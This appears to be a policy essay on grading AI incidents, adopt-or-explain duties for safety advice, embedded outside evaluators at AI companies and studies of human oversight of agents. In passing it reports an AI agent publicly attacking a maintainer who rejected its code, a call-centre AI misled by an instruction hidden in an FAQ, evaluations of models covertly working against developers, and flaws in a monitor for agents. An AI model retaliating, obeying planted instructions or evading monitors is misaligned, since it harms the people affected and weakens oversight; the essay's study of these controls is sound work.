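- Two produced alerts: the Moltbook exposure, and an AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.
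- Three ended in discard: an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the framework works reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a traceable cause. But the same people wrote the criteria and applied them, and no independent panel had decided the right answers beforehand. The ten cases were also notable, so the test can't show how often the framework would escalate something minor.

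The severity gate performed poorly. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories but never 4 in any, and the framework has no way to combine categories. It also doesn't account for who is harmed, even though some of the deepfakes showed children. In the detailed account, both cases escalated only because the harm crossed borders. According to the workshop paper, they instead escalated through the severity gate, after the team grouped the smaller harms under the fourth criterion. The test therefore doesn't establish whether grouping solves the problem.

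### Scales for the people on duty

Staff must be able to work out from their company's own scale what to do in the next hour. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* has four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Response time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | The agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so | Under 1 hour | Unauthorized financial transactions |
| P1 | The agent got around a policy and could cause harm | Under 4 hours | Kill switch failure |
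| P2 | Unusual behaviour, no confirmed harm | Under 24 hours | Unexpected use of tools |
| P3 | Wrong setting, no effect on users | Under 1 week | Misconfigured rule |

Someone must grade the incident and appoint an incident commander within 15 minutes. At P0, staff shut down the agent, cut its network access, preserve its logs and notify the company's lawyers within an hour. The P1 instructions conflict because the general workflow uses the kill switch, while the detailed steps disable only the affected rule or tool. An engineer on night duty shouldn't have to work out which to follow.

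Microsoft's scale also grades actual and possible harm together, so it allows four hours for a failed kill switch but only one hour for a single unauthorized payment. The failed switch is more urgent if the agent can reach every customer's account. Grading near misses and hazards separately would avoid this problem.

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute, classifies an organisation's ability to respond by whether staff can observe what an AI system is doing and whether they can control it. Staff who can do neither are in an unmanaged situation. Those who can observe a fault but not intervene have limited control, and those who can intervene but not find the cause are likely to shut down too much. The guide has no severity grades or response times.

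One of the guide's invented scenarios resembles the refund agent example. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of common questions, and its call-centre AI starts telling customers that returns are free. Return requests flood the warehouse. The company can't find the instruction and its suppliers report nothing wrong, so it suspends the AI altogether. In the better version, monitoring software detects the altered text and switches to a backup copy, so the service continues.

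The retailer could see hourly totals but not which refunds were wrong, and it could only stop all payments or none. Slides from AISI Japan recommend stopping only the affected components and having people take over that work. If the retailer could have sent only the missing-parcel claims to staff, other customers would not have had to wait.

### One event on every scale

Suppose the refund agent pays 400 wrong refunds before anyone notices. At an average of $40 each, the retailer loses $16,000. Each refund was within the agent's permission. The retailer operates in one country, and its payment program has stopped the agent.

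| Scale | Result | Deadline | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's own | Class 1 | 1 hour | One cause, over $10,000 |
| Microsoft | P0, or P2 on a strict reading | 1 hour or 24 hours | Whether payments within the permission can be "unauthorized" |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No class | None | Paying refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses |
| EU Code, SB 53 and RAISE Act | No class | None | The duties fall on the model's developer, and the harm is far too small |
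| Gomez and colleagues | Discard | None | Low severity, in one country |

On Microsoft's scale, P0 seems to fit better, because the agent paid out money that the retailer did not owe. But a strict reader could object that the permission covered every payment, and that the definition mentions harm to individuals or systems but not a company's losses. That reader would choose P2 and have a day to respond.

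P0 also has no minimum dollar amount. The agent makes about 60 wrong refunds in an ordinary week, so if each one were a P0 incident, staff would have to shut the agent down eight or nine times a day. The dollar limits in the retailer's own scale prevent this.

The framework's fourth criterion groups the 400 refunds because they share a technical cause. Their combined financial loss is well below level 4. Their effects are limited to one country and have stopped growing, and they did not come close to causing a catastrophe.

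The result would reverse if the retailer had branches in France and Belgium that each bore some of the loss. Harm would then be confirmed in two countries, so the detailed version would escalate the incident even if each branch had lost only $40, while the workshop version would not. Requiring a minimum amount of harm at the sixth gate would fix this.

A retailer can reasonably treat a $16,000 loss as urgent when a government doesn't. The gap matters more when many businesses share a fault. If the fault lay in the underlying model and 2,000 retailers lost $16,000 each, the total would be $32 million, about 3% of California's threshold. Each retailer could handle its own class 1 incident perfectly without the others learning of it. The losses would be counted together under the fourth criterion only if someone had collected records of them, and none of the four legal rules would require the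 retailers to report them.

### Harm that nobody has counted yet

The first report usually understates an incident, as the head of support's first count did in the retailer's bad week. Gomez and colleagues want assessors to begin with the worst estimate of irreversible harm that fits the first facts, then lower it as they learn more. They draw on an argument from environmental economics that keeping options open is worthwhile when damage may be permanent and better information is coming.

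The worst case is often too pessimistic for grading losses of money. The retailer pays about $34,000 in refunds a day. If someone finds a single wrong refund one day after an update, the worst case is that every refund since the update was wrong. Grading on that basis would put almost any fault in class 1.

A quick sample gives a better estimate. Suppose someone notices the parcel fault after 20 hours, when the agent has paid about $40,000. Four staff check 50 of those refunds at random, which takes an hour at five minutes per refund, and find 14 wrong. This suggests a loss of about $11,000, with a 95% range of roughly $7,000 to $17,000 if wrong refunds are about the same size as others. The rule could assign the class from the top of the range, which would make the incident class 1 that afternoon.

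The EU Code deals with early uncertainty by requiring reports in stages. After the initial report, a developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Small harms that never reach a class

The agent's usual 60 wrong refunds a week cost the retailer about $125,000 a year, nearly eight times as much as the 400 refunds. If the usual errors have many causes that each cost less than $1,000, none will be graded above class 3. The chief operating officer might then never hear about them, but would have to respond to the 400 refunds within an hour.

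Grouping related incidents helps, but the time limit matters. Under the framework, two failures of the same component 31 days apart would probably count separately. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's rules for financial firms use a six-month limit.

Some harms don't occur as separate incidents that can be grouped. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. A rule that required escalation whenever such harm existed would be triggered constantly. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose escalating when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud.

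The normal rate is hard to choose. If OpenAI's figure of 500,000 became the baseline and the trigger were a 20% rise, nobody would have to respond until the number reached 600,000, and 500,000 would count as acceptable. If the company also reset the baseline each year, the rate could grow by 15% a year without firing the trigger and would double in five years. A fixed ceiling would prevent that, but somebody would have to decide how much harm is tolerable. Gomez and Machado call for acceptable baselines in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* but do not propose numbers.

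### When the grader pays for the grade

The retailer's class 1 incidents go to the chief operating officer, so if the head of support counts the losses himself, he has a reason to count slowly or stop at $9,900. The retailer could have finance count them instead. It could also let anyone raise a grade but only someone outside the responsible team lower one, and have the finance director recheck a random sample of class 3 incidents.

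AI developers have the same conflict on a larger scale. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. California's fine of up to $1 million for large developers also covers failing to report an incident. If a developer expected to lose $5 million in sales by reporting an incident, the fine alone would not deter it from staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught. Damage to its reputation might deter it, but only if someone else could reveal the incident. California therefore also protects employees who report serious dangers and accepts incident reports from the public.

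Even an honest developer can miss an incident. Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists had detected them. Under rules that start the clock when the developer learns of an incident, the clock for such a campaign starts only after an intelligence service or a journalist tells the developer.

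## Duties to adopt advice or explain

A severity class can require someone to respond to an incident within the hour without requiring them to take anyone's advice. Under the retailer's separate rule for advice, its head of product could refuse the fraud analyst's cap on refunds as long as he put his reasons in writing. Company codes and financial regulation have used such duties for more than thirty years. The AI versions often have no deadline, or nobody outside the company to read the reasons.

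### From company boards to financial regulators

In 1991, after several British companies collapsed soon after publishing healthy accounts, the London Stock Exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Its report of December 1992 contained a short code for company boards. Under one provision, a board was to have an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors. The committee preferred not to make the code law, because it expected boards to obey the letter of a law and miss its purpose. A listed company could depart from any provision, but it had to say so in its annual report and give its reasons.

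The exchange required this statement but did not judge the reasons. The committee left that to shareholders, who could question the directors, vote against them or sell. Many of the explanations turned out to be thin. In 2014 the European Commission recommended that each one cover five points:

- how the company departed from the code
- why
- how it reached that decision
- when it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary
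- what it does instead, and how that serves the same purpose

After the 2008 financial crisis, legislators applied the idea to specific recommendations that one public body makes to another. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, can recommend that a government or supervisor take some step, and the recipient must "act or explain". In the United States, section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives a similar power to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. FSOC can recommend that an agency set stricter standards for a financial activity it regulates. The agency must impose those standards, impose similar ones that FSOC accepts, or explain its refusal.

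| | Cadbury Code | ESRB recommendation | Dodd-Frank, section 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Companies listed in London and registered in the UK | EU bodies, governments and national authorities | The financial agency responsible for the activity |
| Deadline | Each annual report | A date set in the recommendation | 90 days |
| Form of reply | Public statement, with reasons for each departure | Report of action taken, or a justification for inaction | Written explanation to FSOC |
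| After a poor reply | Shareholders may object or sell | The ESRB informs the EU's political institutions, and Parliament may hold a hearing if the recommendation was public | FSOC reports the failure to Congress |

Neither the ESRB nor FSOC can overrule a recipient that refuses its advice. The pressure comes from a third party, such as a parliament, that learns of the refusal and has its own power over whoever refused. The ESRB also grades the replies and publishes its assessments, so readers can compare a government's weak explanation with its neighbours' better ones.

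The American duty may influence an agency before anyone invokes it. In November 2012, after the Securities and Exchange Commission had failed to agree on reforms to money market funds, FSOC published draft recommendations to the commission for public comment. The commission adopted its own reforms in 2014, and FSOC never issued a final version. The commission also faced other pressures, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of having to explain a refusal contributed to its decision.

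The deadlines in these duties are too long to copy directly for AI. The retailer would release 12 or 13 updates to its refund agent in the 90 days that section 120 allows for one reply.

### Explanation duties in AI law

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and some developers decline to sign it, as Meta did. Kodama and Chen (2026) quote the EU texts that apply to such developers in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff. If the provider of one of the most capable models follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard, Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission expects the provider to explain how its measures comply with the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. It also warns that the provider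 may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

The EU's duty to explain is stricter than the Cadbury Code's. A British company could go without an audit committee if it explained why, whereas a provider outside the EU code must still meet the obligations that the code was written to satisfy. The provider's explanation also goes to a regulator that can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But neither Article 55 nor the guidelines' passage on explanations sets a deadline for the explanation or requires the provider to publish it, so customers and rival developers may never learn what the Commission accepted as adequate.

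California's SB 53 requires less on standards. A large developer must describe in its published framework its approach to incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. It could comply by naming the standards it uses without mentioning those it considered and rejected. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer that includes a demanding standard risks a fine if it falls short, but it can leave the standard out without explaining why.

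The law is stricter about changes, requiring a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public then gets a dated explanation whenever a company weakens a pause trigger, although no official has to find the justification convincing. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

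### Advice at OpenAI

Inside a company, the adviser usually works for the person who receives the advice. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from several departments, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The framework calls for a record of the group's own decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for going ahead. None of these provisions expressly requires leaders who reject a recommendation to record why or disclose that they did so. If the group advised a month's delay and the chief executive launched anyway, OpenAI could publish its case for launching without mentioning the advice.

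An adopt-or-explain duty would take one more sentence in the framework, requiring leadership to give the board committee written reasons before a release that goes against the group's advice. Having to write reasons can change a decision even when few people will read them. In one trial, doctors prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics when they had to justify each prescription in the patient's record.

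OpenAI has followed something close to this procedure with an outside adviser. In 2025, while preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the tests and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, probably because it regarded one urgent item as only partly addressed.

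That item called for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached High. OpenAI first replied that it uses "a holistic process" combining test results with other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The second answer was more specific, but METR could not check it.

OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. Proposals had to concern catastrophic risk and better testing, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and had one reference to a confidential draft removed, although METR says its conclusions did not change. An adopt-or-explain duty applies only to advice given, so a company that sets a narrow scope for advice has fewer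 refusals to explain.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
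2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

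Taken literally, the fourth layer is stricter than adopt-or-explain, because a company has no option to refuse. But a company can still dispute that something is an issue, or decide that a small repair is enough. The accord doesn't set a deadline for the repair or specify how to record such a disagreement. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had fixed everything or very little.

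### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a company, go further than an occasional audit. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, including access like an employee's. Both companies also endorsed editorial independence for evaluators, but *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express based on unnamed sources, describes them as still privately seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. It says they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and that the talks covered having company staff watch the evaluators at work.

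Anthropic disputed that this account described all its talks. OpenAI replied that it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly challenge redactions without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds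 that Anthropic fixed the categories for redaction in advance and may share details of architecture after an internal review when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Only METR has these terms, the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights, while those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has more reason than usual to be cautious about publication on that subject.

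OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares them with Anthropic's agreements. OpenAI's redaction terms for METR and Goodfire are the general practice it described to Reuters in October.

| Assessor | Task | What it may publish | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings, with no veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
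| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons | A review that Anthropic approves | Approval of the review |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limits | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, and whether OpenAI made major redactions | Confidential information |
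| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Results on models outside OpenAI's internal-only group | All results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Lessons and findings as work proceeds | Confidential information |

Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, are the most detailed. OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The terms also restrict publication of what employees tell Apollo. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and how this limits the assessment, but without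 other evidence it can't reveal that the monitor was off.

The reported terms don't require either company to answer a finding. Goodfire's results go first to OpenAI's researchers, who are meant to act on them but don't have to give a reason if they decide not to. Publication puts pressure on a company to respond, but acting on a finding or explaining why not remains voluntary.

thezvi approves of the four assessors but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. They have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and a footnote to the announcement concedes that the agreed scope is narrower. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Three safety researchers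 whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. They have their own quarrel with OpenAI, which ostensibly fired them over how they shared information in an earlier outside collaboration, but anyone can check the narrow scope against the announcement.

OpenAI said in its announcement that its protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality, that assessors helped to shape them, and that the field has no standard terms yet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded work to come, and links them to its commitments under the White House Accord. This explains the limits, which the accord's vague third layer probably permits, but not why Altman's more specific pledge went unmet even though Anthropic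 had given METR much broader access a month earlier.

### A stronger duty, clause by clause

The accord's fourth layer could become an enforceable adopt-or-explain duty with the following changes.

| Clause | Accord | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Advice covered | "Any issues identified" | Every written recommendation from the outside evaluator, which marks each as urgent or ordinary and lists any question that the company kept it from examining |
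| Who answers | Nobody named | The chief executive |
| Deadline | None | Urgent: five working days, and the release or training run waits for the answer. Ordinary: 30 days |
| Answer | The company fixes the issue | Adoption by a stated date, a substitute that the evaluator accepts, or a refusal that names the disputed fact, the evidence and the alternative |
| Reader | Board committee receives reports | Board committee reads each refusal within ten working days and may reverse it |
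| Poor answer | No consequence | A late answer, or a refusal without a checkable fact, counts as adoption |
| Publication | None | The evaluator and the committee receive the full answer at once. The public receives it within 60 days, with redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and the evaluator may say how they affect its conclusions |

The option of an agreed substitute comes from section 120, and the requirement that a refusal name an alternative is the last of the European Commission's five points. Under this wording, OpenAI could not have answered METR's request for criteria by citing a holistic process. It would have had to show METR its thresholds or give a specific reason for withholding them.

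Writing the answers would take little time. By OpenAI's count, it refused eight of METR's 17 recommendations. If explaining each refusal took a researcher six hours and a lawyer two, the total would be 64 hours. Delaying launches while the answers are written would cost more. An urgent recommendation that arrives one working day before a launch could postpone it by four working days, even if the company refuses the advice. If that happened to three of ten major releases a year, at an invented cost of $200,000 a day, the company would lose $2.4 million.

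The waiting rule is practical for a frontier model but unreasonable for weekly changes to a refund agent, so it should apply only to updates in the most severe class. Security fixes should go out immediately, with the adopt-or-explain response to follow. Evaluators could also mark too many items as urgent, and a limit on urgent items per release would make them choose the most important ones.

The evaluator needs a deadline too, because a duty to answer cannot make a company consider advice that arrives after the decision. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. METR had evaluated that model separately before its release.

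The harm from lost confidentiality is harder to estimate. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported finding new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. If OpenAI published a refusal to fix one of them, attackers would learn where to look, and so might a later model trained on the text. Redaction can remove the details from the public version, but the evaluator still holds the full one. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator becomes a more valuable target with each company that confides in it.

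Written refusals can also be used in court. California had just sued OpenAI over its safety practices when the November agreements came out, and a signed refusal of an evaluator's advice would be useful evidence in such a case. The chief executive's lawyers might recommend adopting some advice that the company should refuse. They might also prefer an evaluator who recommends very little. The accord lets each company choose its own evaluator, so the stronger wording would work better if a public body chose the evaluator or at least had to approve the choice.

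## Controlled experiments on justification, grading and approval

An adopt-or-explain duty assumes that people decide better when they have to write down a reason. The best test comes from medicine, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, influenza and acute bronchitis, although the drugs do not help. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month trial of three ways to reduce these prescriptions, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

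### A reason in the patient's record

The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one of the measures, a combination of them or none. Under the duty to justify, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses was asked for a written reason, which went into the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record showed "no justification given". No note appeared if the clinician cancelled the order. The other measures were monthly emails telling clinicians whether they were among the top performers, and a pop-up box suggesting other treatments. Everyone, including the control group, received education on the prescribing guidelines.

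*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) reports a one-year follow-up of the clinicians after the measures ended. The table shows how often visits for these illnesses led to an antibiotic prescription. The follow-up used its own statistical model, so its starting rates differ slightly from those at the end of the trial.

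| Group | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of follow-up | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |

Among clinicians who had to justify prescriptions in writing, the antibiotic prescribing rate fell by 18 percentage points during the trial. USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard* describes this 18-point fall as a reduction compared with the control group. But the control group's rate also fell, by 11 points, so the justification requirement accounts for only about seven. The education, the clinicians' knowledge that they were in a study and a general trend towards fewer antibiotics may explain the rest.

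*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a smaller pilot trial in which none of the same measures had a significant effect on the prescribing rate for these illnesses, though the rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2%. All the clinicians had taken a course beforehand. With so few unneeded prescriptions left, a duty to justify them could do little to reduce the number further.

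The effect also faded once the requests for reasons stopped. At the start of the follow-up, the justification group's rate was 8.1 points below the control group's. A year later it was 1.6 points below, and the difference was no longer significant. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) gives a 95% range of 4.2 to 8.8 points for this 6.5-point loss. More than half of the loss came from clinicians in the justification group increasing their prescribing again, and the rest from continued improvement in the control group.

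The effect of peer comparison lasted better, with 5.5 points of its 9.4-point advantage remaining. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* quotes the researchers as suggesting that clinicians may have quickly noticed that the prompts had gone, and that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. All the clinicians were volunteers, so less willing ones might have responded differently to every measure.

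A company that introduces an adopt-or-explain duty should therefore expect it to work only while it is in force. If the company suspends the duty during a busy launch season, people may soon go back to refusing advice without much thought.

The trial also made the recommended choice easier, because clinicians who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything. That did little harm when the guideline was sound, but an adviser's recommendations are less reliably sound. If the retailer's head of product had accepted the fraud analyst's cap on refunds to save himself an hour of writing, the cap would have affected 3% of honest customers.

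The effort of writing a justification probably affects a large company's decisions less than a clinician's. A clinician who withholds an unneeded prescription may face an awkward conversation with the patient, and a minute of typing is a noticeable burden compared with that. An executive who delays a launch may give up millions of dollars, so a day of staff time spent explaining a refusal to delay will hardly affect the choice. For large companies, an adopt-or-explain duty therefore has to work mainly through the people who read the explanations.

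### Answering to someone before or after deciding

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how expecting to answer to someone affects people's thinking. It covers when accountability reduces errors, has no effect on them or makes them worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People think more self-critically if they expect to answer to an audience that they respect but whose views they don't know, and if they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

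In one of Tetlock's early experiments, people read the evidence from a criminal case and gave too much weight to whatever they read first when reaching a verdict. This bias disappeared in people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained in those who found out only afterwards, when they had already formed an impression.

This is probably because people look for the easiest answer they can defend. They can agree with the audience if they know what it thinks, but otherwise they have to prepare for objections from several directions, which means considering evidence against their own view. Once they have committed themselves, it is easiest to collect arguments for what they did.

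Results from students in a laboratory may not hold in a business. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about an advertisement among professional staff from several advertising agencies. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised information that was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. An AI company's staff usually know whether the chief executive wants to launch, so the reasons they give him may also be chosen for acceptability rather than accuracy.

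Some of these findings could shape an adopt-or-explain duty. A company could require a draft answer to each recommendation before the meeting that decides on a launch. It could also wait until the answer is finished to choose its reader by lot from the independent directors, so that the writer can't tailor it to one person's known opinions. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) called for controlled field trials before intelligence agencies adopted new forms of accountability, but nobody seems to have run one on either of these ideas.

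The antibiotic trial fell between the two timings. The clinician had already picked a drug when the request for a reason appeared, but could still easily cancel the prescription. A chief executive who has announced a launch date is much more committed, and so is more likely to respond to a request for reasons by defending the launch.

### Scoring the same flaw twice

Severity classes work only if people given the same facts choose the same class. Security teams have long dealt with this problem, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A scorer answers eight questions about a software flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score falls into one of five grades, from none to critical, and many companies use the score to help decide which flaws to repair first.

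Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each from written descriptions. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. 68% of the 59 changed the severity grade of at least one repeated flaw.

That figure slightly overstates the inconsistency, because each person had two chances to change a grade. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed grade, 27 up and 24 down. The scorers were therefore inconsistent, but had not become stricter or more lenient.

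Scope, one of the questions that caused far more trouble than others, asks whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. For all five flaws on which Wunder and colleagues compared the answers, about 60% of scorers said no and 40% said yes. For two of these flaws, which let an attacker run code in a website visitor's browser, the answer under the official guidance was yes.

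Adding more graders would not fix this. If five graders judge independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Averaging helps when graders make random mistakes about a clear question, but it reinforces a mistake that most of them share.

Scorers who had used CVSS for longer did no better than newer users. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. One participant chose an answer arbitrarily to get the low score that seemed right.

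Everyday scoring is probably more consistent than this, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and flaws that experts had found troublesome, and because at work a colleague often reviews the score. The result still applies fairly directly to AI incidents, since an engineer on duty also has to grade quickly from an incomplete description.

It favours scales that rely on counts. Two managers who check the same 50 refunds should calculate nearly the same loss and so assign the same class on the retailer's scale, unless the loss is close to a dollar limit. Under the framework of Gomez and colleagues, assessors instead judge whether other developers' systems could share a fault. That question closely resembles Scope, so it will probably produce similar disagreement unless the framework includes many worked examples.

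### Agreement about AI incidents

Researchers have begun to measure how well people and models agree when they classify AI incidents. They often use a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two people agree on 78% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.56. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

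*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared people with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, at deciding whether reports in an incident database matched a topic.

| Topic | Human raters | Average kappa, two people | Average kappa, a person and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries involving autonomous vehicles | 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| AI chatbots | 4 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

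The model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. But each average comes from at most six pairs of raters, which is too few to show that the model is as good as the human raters. One person also agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot reports, possibly because they had seen its labels.

People can agree much more closely if they first practise with the rules. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services into four types of cause. Two raters first tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the cases, settled their disagreements and rewrote the unclear rules. A second labelling of 31 incidents then agreed with the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. A company could test its severity scale on old incidents this way. But the engineers worked from records of past incidents, while a duty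 manager has to choose a class in the first hour.

Model graders might also assign classes more consistently, but they could be consistently wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave people and three leading models the same written definitions of harmful intent and had them label 392 conversations. The three models were unanimous more often than three people were. Some human errors came from choosing one category when several applied, and better instructions might prevent these. However, models trained on similar text can share a misunderstanding, and their agreement would then hide it.

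These tests were about the topic of an incident, its cause or the intent behind a conversation. No one appears to have tested how consistently people grade the severity of an AI incident. The ten cases that Gomez and colleagues assessed don't answer this question, because the people who wrote the criteria also applied them.

### Approving what an agent has done

Reviewers often disagree about which of an agent's actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labeled 125 actions, and their agreement, measured by multi-rater kappa, was 0.52. A company that sends "risky" actions to a person therefore has to decide whose idea of risk to use.

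*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people notice when an agent has done something wrong. Thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a fault that made a check fail, or had a silent fault that passed every check. Each participant worked under all three conditions while the researchers recorded their actions, gaze and heart signals.

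Participants readily noticed a fault when a check failed, but when no check failed they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks or never ran a test that would have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Approval was therefore least reliable when the automatic checks had missed a fault, which is when a company most needs a person to catch it. The automatic checks also missed the retailer's multi-parcel fault, so a reviewer who saw the test results might well have approved the update.

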